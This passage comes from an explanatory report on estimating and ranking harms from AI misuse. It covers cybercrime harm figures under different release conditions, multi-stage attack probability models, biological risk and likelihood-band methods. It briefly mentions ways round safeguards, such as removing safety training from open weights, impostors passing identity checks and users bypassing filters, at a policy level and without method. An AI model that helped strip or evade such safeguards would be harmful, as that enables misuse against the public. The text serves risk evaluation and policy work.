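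The calculation also counts only new attempts, so it leaves out any help AI gives existing attackers. If existing attackers in the first two groups also reached the success rates that the paper assumes for new attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

### Leaving out the common attacks

The model sets the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that this is least realistic for common attacks, where defensive AI is probably most mature, so it also tests weaker versions of the assumption. The total falls to $55.5 billion if defensive AI prevents a quarter of the harm that AI adds through common attacks, and to $30.7 billion if it prevents three-quarters. Removing common attacks altogether leaves $18.25 billion, still far above the paper's reference point of $1 billion a year. That figure comes from California's law, which applies it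 to a single incident rather than a year.

Nearly all of the remaining $18.25 billion depends on the assumption that 60 percent of the extra attacks on large companies succeed. This is the rate at which Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network, where it started with access and faced no defenders. The paper also estimates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities for each step of an attack, which gives 8.4 percent. It reports the sevenfold gap as an open question. With the lower rate, about $2.8 billion would remain.

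The paper's harm estimate would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated network. A developer that used this test as its only cyber threshold would therefore be tracking a capability that accounts for only about a quarter of the estimated harm.

The model also holds the damage per successful attack fixed for each kind of attack, so it leaves out severity uplift. It gives single estimates without Monte Carlo sampling, and these don't show how much of the harm might come from one extreme event.

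### How release conditions change the order

To compare ways of releasing a model, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the added harm by a factor that represents how much of the danger remains. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
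| Public access with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Open weights get a higher multiplier because users can copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into automated tools. When only vetted users have access, the multiplier is 90 times higher for the most capable attackers than for the least capable, because a state could pose as a legitimate customer but hobbyists would rarely pass an identity check.

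How a model is released can change the ranking of misuses as well as the total harm. When only vetted users have access, common attacks fall from 73 to 45 percent of the added harm, and attacks on large companies rise from 27 to 51 percent. A developer that plans a restricted release should rank misuses by the harm that would remain under those restrictions.

The multipliers are guesses too. The paper calculates that safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year. It treats this as a target for auditors to check and doesn't claim that any existing safeguard meets it. Auditors would need to measure how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users bypass filters, and how likely the model is to be stolen.

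The case against unrestricted public access is firmer. If the worldwide cost of cybercrime were $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, public access would still add $13.6 billion under the same assumptions.

### Why there is no figure for biological misuse

The same paper applies its method to biological weapons but doesn't produce a number. In cybercrime, analysts can check their estimates against records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that analysts can't observe how often people attempt them or how often a whole attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Consulting more experts could refine the estimates but wouldn't let analysts test them against outcomes.

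The paper also found no test of AI capability that met all three of its criteria: the best models have not already mastered it, several companies accept it, and it covers a whole attack. Written tests of knowledge cover only the early stages of an attack. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest, but other researchers can't repeat them. The trials gave uplift ratios, without confidence intervals, of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance.

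At $5 million per death, the epidemic forecasts described earlier imply added harm of $6 billion to more than $500 billion a year, depending on the tail exponent. Biology could therefore rank well below the paper's cyber total or far above it, so an evaluator should not treat the missing figure as zero and rank biology below cybercrime.

### Required stages and alternative routes

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* can show where AI would matter most, even without a numerical estimate. It divides a biological attack into broad stages, some limited mainly by information and others by physical work or practical skill. The table shows an invented attack with four required stages, whose chances of success are multiplied to give the attack's overall chance of success.

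| Where AI helps | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.225% |
| Stage 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Stage 4 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.25% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

If stage 4 blocks 99 of every 100 attempts, the overall chance of success can't exceed 1 percent, even with perfect help on the first three stages. AI could reach a perfect score on a test that measured only stage 1 while the risk stayed almost the same.

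The table also shows that AI help with one stage can increase the effect of help with another. When AI helps with all four stages, the chance is 10 percent. Withdrawing help with stage 4 cuts it to 1 percent, and withdrawing help with the first three cuts it to 2.25 percent, so a developer could prevent most of the added risk by restricting either capability. As shown earlier, restricting just one capability would not do this against attackers who can switch between complete plans.

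A difficult stage lowers the risk less if there is more than one way past it. Suppose stage 4 has three other routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success. With perfect help at the other stages, an attacker who can try only one route then completes the whole attack 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. One who can try all four routes completes it about 28 percent of the time, if success on each is independent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that some stages of a biological attack do have alternative routes, and that a single small probability for such a stage understates the risk.

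However, treating the routes as independent can overstate the risk. If an attacker would fail on every route for the same reason, such as a lack of practical skill, trying another adds little to the chance of success.

Success rates at different stages are also correlated, because they depend on the group's skill. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and pass each of two stages 90 percent of the time, while the other half pass each 10 percent of the time. Then 41 percent of groups pass both stages. Multiplying the average success rates of 50 percent at each stage would give 25 percent, which is too low because the groups that pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones. To avoid this error, the paper defines each probability for a given type of attacker who has passed all the earlier stages.

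The difficult stages may also become easier. The paper cites AI systems that design experiments and guide people through laboratory work in real time, though nothing it cites demonstrates a complete attack. It concludes that evaluators can rely on these obstacles only if they keep checking that the stages are still difficult.

### Many weak attackers or a few powerful ones

The number of required stages also affects which attackers matter most. In 2020, Sandberg and Nelson proposed a risk-chain model that compares many weak actors with a few powerful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of passing any stage, 10 powerful actors each have a 90 percent chance, and everyone tries once.

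| Required stages | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

Weak actors cause most successful attacks when an attack has up to three stages, and powerful actors do when it has four or more. If an AI system completed one stage of a four-stage attack for the weak actors, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 10, overtaking those of the powerful actors. In a six-stage attack, the same help would raise their expected successes only from 0.01 to 0.1.

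An evaluator can therefore justify prioritizing novice uplift for short attacks and expert uplift for long ones. But total harm also depends on how much damage each success does. If a powerful actor's success did ten times as much damage as a weak actor's, powerful actors would still cause most of the harm in the four-stage attack after AI had helped the weak ones.

### Bands instead of exact figures

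Some analysts use likelihood bands instead of exact probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method that engineers use for nuclear reactors. Assessors work through a long list covering an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it could damage. For each risk, they trace a path from the system to the harm, or from the harm back to the system. They then choose one of six severity levels and a likelihood band, and record their evidence and assumptions.

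The list is meant to stop assessors from looking only at familiar dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less detail on each risk in return, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They report results by category of risk because a single total would hide the differences between categories. Their spreadsheet tool was still in early user testing when they described it.

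The method uses bands partly to reduce false precision, but as in a risk matrix, two risks with the same pair of ratings can still differ greatly. An evaluator could use it to find neglected risks and then estimate the leading ones more precisely.

When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid underestimating the risk. This caution makes sense when deciding whether a system is safe enough, but it can distort a ranking, because the risks people understand least will tend to move up. Overestimates also multiply along a chain of events, so if assessors choose twice the true probability at each of five stages, the result is 32 times too high.

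### Is the precision false?

The National Research Council's reviewers criticized the 2006 bioterrorism assessment for giving an illusion of precision, and the newer models are open to the same criticism. A total of $67.90 billion looks accurate to the nearest $10 million, but the top of the range for the baseline behind it is ten times the bottom, and a busy official may remember only the total.

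Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which they can't do with qualitative assessments alone. For example, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* publishes its inputs and not just a rating such as "high", readers can see that two estimates of the same success rate differ sevenfold, or work out what happens if existing criminals also benefit from AI.

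This defence applies only to questions that somebody has asked. Neither cyber model separately estimates the tail of the damage distribution or includes attackers who switch to another plan, so experts could agree on every published input and still get the ranking wrong. Agreement can also mislead when one language model plays all five simulated experts, because their opinions are not independent. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' answers varied less than those of the human experts.

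A ranking can be more reliable than the figures behind it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, every dollar figure is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, so an error in the baseline changes the total but not the order of the attacks. The order can change if the paper divides the baseline incorrectly, so evaluators most need to check the inputs that determine that division.

Evaluators could report this kind of uncertainty as the percentage of simulations in which one misuse causes more harm than another. Suppose a model gives median estimates of $2 billion a year for one misuse and $1 billion for another, and either could be about five times higher or lower. If the errors are independent, the first misuse causes more harm in 69 percent of simulations, so the ranking is quite uncertain. If most of the uncertainty comes from a baseline that both estimates share, the percentage will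 be higher, and evaluators can rely more on the ranking.
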